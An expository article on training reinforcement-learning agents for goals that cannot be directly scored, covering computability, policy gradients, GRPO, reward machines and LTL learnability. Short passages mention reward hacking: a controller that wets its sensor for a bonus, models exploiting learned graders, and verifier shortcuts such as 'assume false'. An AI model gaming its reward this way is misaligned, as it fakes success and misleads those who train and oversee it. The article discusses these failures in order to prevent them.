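# Training agents on goals that cannot be directly evaluated or explicitly computed

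## What makes a goal impossible to evaluate?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, something scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This works well for a game with a points total, but not for many other goals that people can state exactly. For example, a mathematician can define a number that no computer will ever finish calculating, and a city can want a bridge that will still stand in two hundred years. Whether an agent can pursue such a goal, and whether training can give it one, depends first on why no score is available.

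The owner of a tomato bed uses an automatic controller to water it, and wants plenty of ripe fruit by the end of September without wasting water. The owner's *objective* is the kilograms of fruit, minus one for every thousand litres of water used. It measures how good each possible course of the summer would be. The *history* is the full sequence of what the controller observes and does, such as a moisture reading, valve open, another reading, valve shut. The *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that picks the next action based on the history so far. An *evaluator* is a procedure that someone can actually run to get a score, which here means weighing the fruit, reading the water meter and subtracting. The *training signal* is the set of numbers the learning algorithm uses to change the policy. It could be the evaluator's score, which is available once a year. An owner who doesn't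 want to wait that long could instead use an hourly bonus for moist soil. This bonus is a *proxy*, a quantity that is easy to score and stands in for the objective. A policy can earn the bonus by keeping the moisture sensor wet, even if that much water rots the roots.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) defines an objective as a function κ that assigns a real number to every infinite sequence of states and actions. A policy's value is then E[κ(w)], the average of κ over the sequences w that the policy and its environment produce. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), a study of an idealised agent, uses an older convention in which every percept contains an observation and a reward. When rewards arrive with the data in this way, something outside the agent has already done the evaluation, but a function κ can be written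 down even if nobody is able to evaluate it.

### Stating, evaluating, ranking, training

Stating a goal means specifying which outcomes are better than others. Evaluating means scoring one outcome, ranking means determining which of the available actions serves the goal better, and training means changing a policy until its choices serve the goal well. Each of the last three can often be done without the one before it.

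It can be possible to rank two options without evaluating either. Suppose someone offers a choice between a dollar for every prime number below 2^(2^100) and a dollar for every prime below 2^(2^101). Nobody can work out either sum, but everybody should choose the larger bound. Being able to evaluate an outcome also doesn't always help rank the options when a decision is due. Weighing a harvest in September is little help to someone deciding in June whether to open the irrigation valve. Even a good evaluator may be useless for training if each evaluation takes too long. If the learning algorithm needs ten thousand attempts and each takes a summer, training will take longer than a human lifetime.

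*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an essay on decision theory, lays out the case for the opposite view, that an agent's utility function (its objective) must be computable because the agent has to use it in calculations. If the agent can only search over the function as a black box, the function is useless unless the agent can evaluate it. This is a fair argument about black boxes, but the two offers of prime money have definitions that anyone can read and reason about.

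### The halting problem

A function is *computable* if a program can return its value, to any chosen accuracy, after finitely many steps. The definition allows approximation because a real number can have infinitely many digits. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, explain why the modern definition requires fractions within 1/2^n of the number instead of its digits in order. A program that adds 0.2222… and 0.7777… digit by digit cannot safely print the first digit, because a carry from a much later digit could turn 0.999… into 1.000…. A program that only has to approximate the sum avoids this problem because it doesn't need to know whether a carry will occur.

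The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H answered this correctly in every case. We could then write a program q that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If H returns "yes", q loops forever, and if H returns "no", q stops. When q is run on its own text, it halts exactly when H answers that it does not, so H is wrong about this case and no such H exists. Textbooks usually credit the proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu find neither the problem nor this argument there, although Turing did prove closely related results. Stephen Kleene gave the argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis's 1958 book uses the name "halting problem".

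Halting has a one-sided test, which is to run the program and wait. If the program stops, the answer is yes, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day. Halting is therefore *semidecidable*, meaning that a program can confirm every true case in finite time but may run forever on a false one. The opposite property, running forever, is not even semidecidable. If a program could confirm every true case of it, we could solve the halting problem by running that program alongside the simple test and waiting for either to finish.

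For some questions, no test can confirm either a yes or a no. Turing's central problem was whether a program will print infinitely many digits, which Hamkins and Nenu note is strictly harder than the halting problem. They illustrate it with a program that prints a digit whenever it finds a new pair of primes two apart. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs, and no printout, however long, would settle the question.

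An objective can also be uncomputable when every ingredient is simple. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) constructs two deterministic worlds, both easy to compute, and considers the class of policies that always return their next action in finite time. If an objective respects a certain ordering of policies and rates one particular policy strictly above another, no single algorithm can approximate its value to any requested accuracy for all policies in this class. It may still be possible to compute lower bounds that keep improving, but there is no rule for when to stop.

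### Four reasons

For some objectives, no program can compute the score. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example close to practice. It assumes a judge, a program that takes an AI model's input and output and returns true or false. Running the judge is enough to assess one output, but no program can determine in general whether an arbitrary model would pass on every possible input. Given any supposed verifier, one can build a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. This result concerns arbitrary models, and Melo and colleagues point out that a designer can still build a particular model that always passes. The designer takes any model that is sure to halt and adds a filter that replaces each output the judge rejects with one it accepts. An objective without a general evaluator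 may therefore still be achievable. Goals about an endless future, such as one that depends on whether anyone ever presses a button, are a natural test of this. They raise the questions of whether experience can teach such a goal, whether an agent can pursue it anyway, and whether checkable evidence such as a proof can replace the missing verdict.

A different problem arises when a program for computing the goal exists but could never finish in practice. Mundici and Sieg (1998) stress in *Computability theory* that computability is an idealised notion that puts no limit on time or space. The number of primes below N = 2^(2^100) is computable in this sense, and the method is easy to describe. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives this example and compares it to a proposal to define an AI's goal as whatever a simulated human would conclude after centuries of reflection.

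The fastest methods that *Computing π(N)* (Hirsch, Kessler and Mendlovic, 2022) describes or improves on take roughly √N steps to count the primes below N. For N = 2^(2^100), that is 2^(2^99) steps, a number with about 1.9 × 10^29 digits. *Computational capacity of the universe* puts the total for all of cosmic history at no more than 10^120 elementary operations on 10^90 bits, and 10^120 has only 121 digits. The answer itself would fit in that many bits, since it takes only about 10^30 to write down, and dividing N by its natural logarithm approximates it to about one part in 10^30. But no known method can feasibly give the exact count, or even determine whether it is odd or even, though nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. The question for goals of this kind is therefore whether an agent can reason about a calculation without running it. A related idea is to train on consistency conditions,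 which are equations that the right answers must satisfy together. For example, the count below N must equal the count up to N/2 plus the number of primes in between.

Other scores depend on facts the evaluator never observes. Suppose the moisture sensor sits beside the dripper, while the far end of the tomato bed is dry. A summer with healthy roots and a summer with dead ones can then produce identical readings. Any procedure that uses only the readings must score both summers the same, so if the objective rates them differently, the procedure is wrong about at least one. A second sensor might fix this, but a faster computer would not. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) argues more broadly that, for complex real-world goals, it is incredibly difficult or impossible to build the "utility oracle" that some agent designs assume, a built-in function that assigns a consistent value to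 any state of the world. In practice, people can often check some of the cases, for example by digging up a few plants. Whether training on these cases carries over to the rest is an important empirical question.

Finally, there are goals that only human judgement can assess. It takes a reader to tell whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, even though the whole letter is visible and judging it requires no long calculation. At five minutes a letter, reading a million training attempts would take more than 83,000 hours, or about forty years of full-time work. Readers also tire and disagree. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* says that people do not agree on what "human values" means, and that philosophers have not agreed even on a method for ethics. Where people disagree in this way, the goal is not fully stated until somebody decides whose judgement counts, so the problem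 arises before evaluation begins. Where the judges roughly agree, a second model can be trained to predict their scores and grade the attempts in their place, which raises the question of what an agent learns when a learned grader stands in for the goal.

### What a finite table can and cannot supply

Only infinite families of questions can be uncomputable. Every function on a finite set of cases is computable if its answers are things a program can print, such as whole numbers or fractions, because a program can list each case with its answer in a table. That program exists even if nobody knows how to fill in the table. For example, the answer to a single yes-or-no question is computable because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct.

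*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work it can take to fill in one entry of such a table. The busy beaver function S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n internal states and two symbols takes, starting from a blank tape. (A Turing machine is a minimal mathematical model of a computer.) No program computes S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Any n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never halt. This doesn't rule out finding a single value such as S(5). To prove that S(5) is 47,176,870, the collaboration had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Programs that each handle a large family of machines settled nearly all of them, and 13 needed individual proofs. One of the 13 falls into a repeating loop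 only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. Allen Brady, who had proved S(4) = 107, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

Whether certain six-state machines halt is an open problem, and Blanchard and colleagues believe these cases are mathematically hard. One 748-state machine halts only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, contradicts itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(748) if it is consistent, even though a correct table for the 748-state machines exists.

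Training episodes of bounded length are finite in this way. Suppose the tomato controller reads the moisture on a 16-level scale every hour, opens or shuts the valve, and stops after 100 days. That makes 32 possibilities an hour for 2,400 hours, or about 10^3612 histories. Any objective that gives each history a score that can be written out in full is computable. This includes an objective that treats each history as the text of a program and scores it 1 if that program halts and 0 otherwise. Such an objective is computable in the strict sense, but nobody has or can run a program that computes it.

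Results about AI models divide along the same line. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a finding by Agarwal on checking whether a system satisfies a given alignment property (a condition on its behaviour) for all inputs. The problem is undecidable for systems that can run any program. For feed-forward networks, which always finish, it is only NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the word "unverifiability" because the safety of a fixed finite structure is decidable, though the check is intractable in the worst case. Melo and colleagues describe a brute-force check that tries all 2^L inputs to a network with L bits of input. At L = 400, about the length of a fifty-character sentence, that takes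 more than 10^120 trials.

Theorems about the infinite case remain relevant when episodes are bounded. If an objective is uncomputable over histories of every length, no single program can score them all, and any method that works up to one length will fail at some greater length. Busy beaver researchers face this problem, having settled the five-state case but not the six-state one.

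## What does training need from an objective?

We can define exact objectives for a network that forecasts tomorrow's soil moisture, a controller that waters tomatoes, and a program that reports the number of primes below 2^(2^100). These objectives differ greatly in how much they help a learning algorithm.

The forecaster has a *differentiable loss*, a measure of error whose slope can be found with calculus. If the loss is the squared error, (forecast − reading)², then a forecast of 40 and a reading of 30 give a slope of 2 × (40 − 30) = 20. The slope is positive, so lowering the forecast would reduce the loss. The chain rule turns this into a separate correction for each of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so a single reading can correct millions of them at once.

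The tomato owner has only an evaluator that returns one score each September and no slope. Nobody can say how many more grams of fruit the bed would have grown if the valve had opened ten minutes earlier on 3 July, because the effect depends on soil, weather and roots. The prime count has a definition but no evaluator, so a program that reports a candidate answer gets neither a slope nor a score.

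### The policy gradient

Nobody can differentiate a tomato bed, but it is possible to differentiate the policy. Let τ be one complete attempt, which is a finite history, and let R(τ) be its score. Write P(τ) for the probability that the attempt happens. The average score is then

J = Σ P(τ) R(τ), summed over all possible attempts.

Changing the policy's parameters changes how often each attempt happens but not what it scores. So if ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to all the parameters,

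∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ).

The second step uses the fact that the slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P. The sum is now an average over attempts, which the agent can estimate by making some. P(τ) is a product of two sets of probabilities, those with which the policy chose its actions and those with which the world responded. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the world's part drops out because it doesn't depend on the parameters. Writing π(τ) for the policy's part leaves the *policy gradient*:

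∇J = E[R(τ) ∇log π(τ)].

The formula comes from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. Work on today's language models still cites it, including *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). In practice, the agent makes a batch of attempts. For each attempt, the algorithm computes the parameter change that would make that attempt more likely and multiplies the change by the attempt's score. It then averages the results over the batch and takes a small step in that direction.

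Suppose a controller makes a single choice, whether to open the valve. It has one parameter θ and opens the valve with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Opening scores 3 and staying shut scores 1. The slope of log π with respect to θ is 1 − p when the valve opens and −p when it stays shut. At p = ½, multiplying each score by its slope gives 3 × ½ = 1.5 for opening and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 for staying shut. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 0.5. Someone who knew the whole problem could check this directly, because J = 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and its slope with respect to θ is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = ½.

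The algorithm uses R only as a number attached to each sampled attempt. It doesn't need R's formula or derivative, so R can be discontinuous or a black box. The scores can also be random, because scores that are right on average give a gradient that is right on average. For example, the score from one judge picked at random from a thousand can replace the mean score of all thousand, though the gradient will be noisier.

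The algorithm needs values of R, which a definition alone may not provide. For example, a program might print a candidate for the prime count, with R defined as 1 for the correct count and 0 for any other. If the correct count is unknown, the algorithm can compute ∇log π(τ) but has no value of R to multiply it by. Using a constant instead doesn't help, because the probabilities of all attempts always add up to 1, so ∇log π(τ) averages to zero, and so does any constant times it. Without values of R, the algorithm can't make an update towards the objective, however precisely the objective is defined. Values of a proxy would only produce an update towards the proxy.

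Subtracting a fixed *baseline* from every score leaves the average gradient unchanged and can remove much of the noise. With a baseline of 2 in the valve example, the two attempts contribute 1 × ½ and (−1) × (−½), so either one alone gives the correct gradient of 0.5.

### Automatically checked answers

Current training of language models on mathematics and programming relies on this kind of baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the company DeepSeek, describes an influential version. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program scores them. A mathematical answer must appear in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule can compare it with the known solution. A compiler and a set of test cases check code. The model can also earn points for laying out its reasoning in the required format.

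The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer i has score r_i, its *advantage* is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and A_i takes the place of R in the policy gradient. With one correct answer among eight, the correct one gets about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. *MulFeRL* (2026) proves that, apart from the algorithm's safeguards, the update on such a mixed group raises the average log-likelihood of the successes relative to the failures. The safeguards are a cap on the incentive to change an answer's probability within one batch and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

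DeepSeek started from a model that had not been trained on worked reasoning examples beyond its general pre-training. Training raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose answers are numbers, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 10,400 steps and scored 512 answers at each, about 5.3 million in total. Only the final answer counted towards accuracy, so a correct number reached by faulty reasoning earned full marks. DeepSeek avoided using learned graders as stand-ins for the goal on these tasks because it had seen models exploit them.

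The method is still in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models with GRPO and then distilling more than ten of them into one. Rules and test cases score answers that are easy to check, and the model itself grades other attempts against written criteria. Kimi K2 also uses the group's mean score as its baseline, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026).

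GRPO also works for agents that take many steps. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) applies it unchanged to sequences of actions and observations, and computes the gradient only over the agent's actions, just as the world's part dropped out of the derivation above. The total execution time grows with the number of attempts, the number of steps and the time each step takes. Eight attempts of 50 one-minute steps take almost seven hours for one task if the attempts run one after another.

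### When every attempt gets the same score

Suppose a policy makes eight independent attempts at a question, and each scores 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. If each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^8, about 57%. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, it is 1 − 0.999^8, about 0.8%.

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, because every score equals the group's mean. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate. For hard questions, this is roughly G × p.

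| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 999 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the algorithm has to go through about 125 groups of eight attempts to find one it can learn from. The starting model's success rate therefore matters a great deal, and even a perfect checker doesn't help a model that never succeeds. DeepSeek's starting model averaged 15.6% on AIME. On a question that a model answers correctly at that rate, a group of 16 attempts contains a success about 93% of the time.

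When all scores are equal, the formula for the advantage is zero divided by zero. *Know What You Know* (2026) notes that implementations set the advantage to zero. Any drift penalty still applies, however, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that with only this penalty left, a model can drift or even unlearn on hard questions.

This happens often. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers while training a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 69% had a zero gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, adds that as the model improves, the range of questions it can still learn from shrinks. It recommends recording the share of groups with equal scores from the first step, since learning can stop while the other measurements look fine. One widely used variant, DAPO, filters out such groups, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026)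 describes. This avoids processing useless groups but doesn't make hard questions easier.

Part of the trouble comes from subtracting the group mean, which gives every answer an advantage of zero when all of them are wrong. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proposes a fixed advantage of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A group of failures then makes each sampled answer less likely, which on average raises the chance that a future group contains a success. But the effect is weak when successes are rare. The gradient of the success rate p is p times the average of ∇log π over successful attempts, so the useful part of the signal is tiny at p = 1/1,000 compared with the random updates away from particular wrong answers, and it is zero at p = 0.

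Even with a mixed group, training depends on how accurate the checker is. *Checking the Checkers* points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

### Compiling a formula into a signal

A training signal that arrives only on success is called *sparse*. The usual remedy is to give partial credit, which a program can sometimes derive from the goal if the goal is written as a formula.

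*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) does this for errands such as "fetch the coffee, then take it to the office". A *reward machine* has a finite set of internal states, including a starting state and, for tasks that end, some terminal states. One rule determines which state comes next when certain events occur, and another determines the reward. In the coffee task, the machine starts in state u₀, "no coffee yet", and moves to u₁, "has coffee", when the agent picks up coffee. When the agent then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and the task ends. If the agent breaks one of the decorations in the building, the task ends with no reward.

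The agent sees the reward machine's state as well as its own surroundings. It needs both because arriving at the office earns a reward of 1 with coffee and nothing without it, even though the agent is in the same place. Reward machines can express sequences, loops, alternatives and safety conditions, but they can't count without limit because they have only finitely many states. They can also run forever, but it is harder to say whether an agent can learn a formula about an endless future from experience.

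So far the coffee machine gives a reward only at the end. Adding a bonus of 1 for picking up the coffee would give the agent earlier feedback, but it can also change which policy is best. Suppose one coffee station is one step from the agent and nine steps from the office, while another is four steps from each. A reward on step n is multiplied by 0.9^(n−1), so later rewards count for less. Without the bonus, the trip through the nearer station takes ten steps and is worth 0.39, while the trip through the farther one takes eight and is worth 0.48. With the bonus, the trips are worth 1.39 and 1.21, so the agent takes the slower route to the office because it gets the bonus sooner.

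*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. If terminal states have potential zero, the discounted sum of these additions over a whole attempt cancels to −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

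Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the reward machine. For the coffee task, Φ is −0.9 before the pickup and −1 after it. Waiting without coffee then gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 a step, and waiting with it gives 0.1. Breaking a decoration before the pickup gives 0.9, but this is no advantage over waiting forever, which also gives a discounted total of 0.9, and delivering the coffee gives 0.9 on top of the value of the delivery. The shaped signal can still mislead a learner for a while, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

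A learner can also use the machine without changing any rewards. An agent that enters the office without coffee gets nothing, but under the machine's rules, the same step would have earned 1 if the agent had been carrying coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues also train the learner on these hypothetical steps, one for each state of the machine. This requires more than the policy gradient does, because the learner uses the definition to calculate scores for situations it hasn't been in.

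Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary learning from the machine's own rewards. In the office world, a small grid, both shaping and hypothetical steps helped, and hypothetical steps led quickly to optimal behaviour on all four tasks. They call ordinary learning hopeless in a larger grid modelled on Minecraft. But shaping made every method worse in a world of moving balls, where positions and speeds vary continuously.

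A third method trains a separate policy for each subgoal, with a bonus for reaching it. This works well when the best way to reach each subgoal is also best for the whole task. The method often learned fastest at first but then settled on a worse final policy, for the reason the two coffee stations illustrate. When a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points, this method ran at full speed to each point and overshot. It completed about six laps, while the learner with hypothetical steps braked in time and averaged nine. Ordinary learning did no better than random after 30 million steps. But when the same robot had to run straight to a distant target and got its main reward only there, the subgoal method did best.

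A formula can also yield a graded score for how close an attempt comes to satisfying it, which researchers in formal methods call its *robustness*. The score for each basic condition is the margin by which it is met or missed, positive if met and negative if missed. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" the highest. If "at the office" means within one metre of the door, an agent that fetches the coffee but gets no closer than five metres scores −4, and one that gets no closer than 20 metres scores −19. Both would score 0 on a yes-or-no check, but the graded scores differ, so an agent can learn from a group of attempts that all fail.

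Averaging these margins can also change which policy scores best. Suppose the goal is to keep the soil above 30% moisture all summer. One controller succeeds by one percentage point in nine summers out of ten and misses by 20 points in the tenth, so its average margin is −1.1. Another misses by one point every summer, so it scores higher, with an average of −1, even though it never meets the goal.

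Training on program verification also uses partial credit. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier, a tool that tries to prove that a program meets its stated requirements. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) turns the verifier's output into a staged reward. The method also has to block shortcuts, such as weakening the requirements or inserting the statement "assume false", from which anything can be proved. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses the verifier's explanations for a more detailed signal and reports a rise from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out Dafny problems. This signal did better than the others tested, but the system also included a separate proof-writing model, so the reward may not account for the whole gain.

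### Goals about the world outside the formula

A reward machine needs a detector for its events. In the office world, detection is trivial because "coffee" is a marked square on a grid. The forum post *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* asks what would replace that square in a real kitchen. Defining "I have coffee" in terms of atoms seems as unpromising as defining "cat" in terms of pixels. Giving the instruction in English assumes that the machine already converts English into goals and pursues them. Having a person say after each attempt whether there is coffee would work, but then the goal comes from training instead of being specified in advance. The post treats Go and proof search as easy cases because their goals concern formal systems.

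Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes a similar argument about agents that plan. Such an agent predicts the results of many plans, scores each result and carries out the best plan. The scoring requires a "utility oracle", which he doubts anyone can build. His example is an agent meant to maximise the number of paperclips in the reachable universe. The goal can be stated in one sentence, but Millidge asks what the scoring function would take as its input.

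The function's input could be what the agent observes. The designers would then need to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like through the agent's sensors. Paperclips out of view would not count, so the agent could score well by watching the ones it already had. A new camera could also break the function. The input could instead be the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world, which can include paperclips that it isn't looking at. But then the designers would have to understand in advance how a future system represents the world, and the function would fail if the system later learned to represent it differently. Millidge concludes that the agent will have to learn its scoring function from examples of states with scores attached, though he says he cannot prove this.

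The argument against writing the whole function by hand is strong, but it doesn't show that all of it must be learned. An agent could learn to recognise paperclips and count them with a fixed rule, as a reward machine combines event detectors with fixed transitions. Millidge regards a learned translation between human concepts and the agent's internal state as essentially the same as a learned scoring function, and he is right that a planner could exploit mistakes in either. Separating recognition from counting still helps, because people can inspect and change the counting rule without retraining the detector, and can test the detector by showing it paperclips.

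The argument also applies more to planning than to training. The policy gradient needs scores for attempts that took place, and these can come from outside the agent. A factory can weigh the paperclips a robot made that day, and DeepSeek's checker scored millions of answers without a learned reward model. Neither the robot nor the language model needs a built-in function for scoring its own internal states. But no scale can weigh all the paperclips in the distant future, so the goal as Millidge states it has no outside evaluator either. An agent might still reason that one plan leads to more paperclips than another without scoring either, just as anyone can choose between the two offers of prime money. That example doesn't settle whether such reasoning works for goals in general.

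Millidge's solution is to learn a scoring function, which requires examples with correct scores. People can supply these for paperclips and cups of coffee. Whether the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is odd is a purely formal question, so there is no difficulty in connecting words to the world, but nobody can supply a correctly scored example.

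## Which goals written in logic can be learned from experience?

An agent's answer for the number of primes below 2^(2^100) can't be usefully scored because calculating the correct number takes too long. Goals about an endless future also lack a score, because the attempt never ends. A delivery robot with the goal "eventually reach the depot" may go a year without getting there and still succeed tomorrow.

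Suppose the robot stands at a gate with a red button and a blue button. Each press of one button has a small chance p of opening the gate to the depot, and each press of the other has the same chance of locking the gate for good. Otherwise nothing happens and the robot can press again. The robot doesn't know which button is which.

This is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states (at the gate, in the depot, locked out), a finite set of actions (red, blue), a starting state, and a table giving the probability of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. Once the robot is in the depot or locked out, it stays there forever, so every history is infinitely long.

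*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, is a language for stating goals about such histories. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer systems. An LTL formula combines statements that are true or false at each step, such as "in the depot", using "and", "or", "not" and four words about time. "Next" refers to the following step. "Eventually" requires something to be true at some step from now on, and "always" requires it at every step. "A until B" requires B to happen at some point and A to hold at every step before that. The words can be nested, so "always eventually in the depot" means that the robot is in the depot infinitely often.

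The formulas differ in what a finite piece of history can settle if nothing else is known about the environment:

| Goal | Can a finite history confirm it? | Can a finite history refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the depot at the third step | Yes | Yes |
| Eventually in the depot | Yes | No |
| Always not locked out | No | Yes |
| Not locked out until in the depot | Yes | Only if the lockout comes first |
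| Always eventually in the depot | No | No |
| Eventually always in the depot | No | No |

When a formula is the objective, a history scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if not. A policy's value is the probability that following it produces a history that satisfies the formula.

### What counts as learning

Bad luck in what the robot observes can keep it from finding the best policy, so the usual standard is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, learning. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. The learner acts in the environment, observes the results, and can return to the starting state at any time. After N steps it must produce a policy whose value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best achievable value.

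An objective is *PAC-learnable* if there is a bound on N that depends only on ε, δ, the number of states and the number of actions, and that works in every environment of that size. The bound can't depend on the transition probabilities, since the learner isn't given them.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, showed that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in this sense if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that the verdict is always settled within some fixed number of steps H. Only the first goal in the table qualifies. Their definition also requires N to grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but the other formulas would not be learnable even without this requirement.

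The positive half of the theorem is easier to prove. If the first H steps determine whether the agent has met the goal, the agent can treat that result as a reward at the end of an H-step task, and algorithms with PAC guarantees for fixed-length tasks already exist.

### One chance in a million

For the negative half, suppose p is one in a million. A robot that keeps pressing the right button will get into the depot with probability 1, because the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, shrinks to zero as n grows. If p were exactly zero, the robot would never get in. But the chance that the right button works even once in 1,000 presses is 1 − 0.999999^1000, or about 0.1%. So in about 999 of every 1,000 such runs, a working button looks the same as a dead one, and the robot can't tell the red button from the blue one.

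Until a press has an effect, the robot can only guess which button is right. In one possible world the red button opens the gate, and in another the blue one does. Some press will eventually have an effect, and that button takes the robot to the depot in one world and locks it out in the other. A policy's success probabilities in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, however it chooses between the buttons. If it succeeds 90% of the time in one world, it succeeds 10% of the time in the other. The best policy for each world always succeeds, so for any ε below ½, no policy is within ε of the best in both.

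So if the learner sees nothing happen, it fails at least half the time in one of the two worlds. The chance of seeing nothing in N steps is at least (1 − p)^N, which means that the failure probability is at least ½(1 − p)^N. Keeping this below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is about 1.6 million steps when p = 10^−6 and 1.6 billion when p = 10^−9. Since p can be as small as we like while the numbers of states and actions stay the same, no bound on N works for every environment. Yang and colleagues show that this holds even if the learner can jump to any state and try any action there.

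Not knowing which button is right does little harm when the task has a deadline. If the goal is to reach the depot within 1,000 steps, the right button succeeds only 0.1% of the time, so choosing the wrong one lowers the robot's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. Without a deadline, a difference too small to notice in any single press determines whether the robot ever reaches the depot.

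The argument extends to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a pattern of events that would give it one truth value if repeated forever, but after any finite number of repeats, some continuation would give it the opposite value. For "always not locked out", the pattern is staying at the gate and the continuation is a lockout. One can then build two worlds in which the pattern repeats until a rare event happens, and in which the buttons again have opposite effects.

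Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms for LTL goals on the two-button problem and on a second environment. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001 in the two-button problem, the algorithms needed more samples to have a 90% chance of finding a policy within 0.1 of the best. They do learn, but someone who doesn't know p can't tell how many samples are enough.

### Scores that settle early

Many objectives assign a graded score instead of pass or fail. In their 2023 paper on computably continuous objectives, Yang and colleagues showed that such an objective is PAC-learnable if it is bounded and uniformly continuous. An objective is *uniformly continuous* if for every error ε there is a horizon H such that any two histories that agree on their first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

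A yes-or-no goal is uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary, because scores of 0 and 1 that differ by less than 1 must be equal. "Eventually in the depot" is not finitary, because two histories can agree for any number of steps before one robot reaches the depot and the other never does.

Discounted rewards pass. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, as in the coffee task. Everything after step H can add at most

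0.9^H + 0.9^(H+1) + … = 0.9^H / (1 − 0.9) = 10 × 0.9^H.

For an error of 0.01, 0.9^H must be at most 0.001, which first happens at H = 66. Whatever happens after 66 steps can change the score by at most 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99 the horizon is 917 steps, and with 0.999 it is 11,508. The horizon grows without limit as the factor approaches 1.

Each attempt lasts 66 steps, but learning may take far more than 66 attempts. To handle any uniformly continuous objective, the proof cuts each history off at step H, fills in the rest with an arbitrary repeated step, and uses the resulting score as a reward at the end. Because this score can depend on everything that happened, the proof treats each distinct history as a separate state. With three states and two actions, each step has six possibilities, so there are more than 10^51 histories of 66 steps. The number of samples has a finite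 bound, but the bound can be far too large to be practical, and the 2023 definition of learnability doesn't require it to be a polynomial. Ordinary discounted rewards avoid this growth in the number of states because what comes next depends only on the current state.

This theorem covers only the number of samples needed and assumes that the learner is given the score of any history. Yang and colleagues prove that a learner that has to calculate the scores itself can still learn the objective if it is computable. A program that approximates the score stops after reading a finite part of the history, so later events can't change the score by much. Because each step has only finitely many possibilities, a single horizon works for all histories, and a program can find it.

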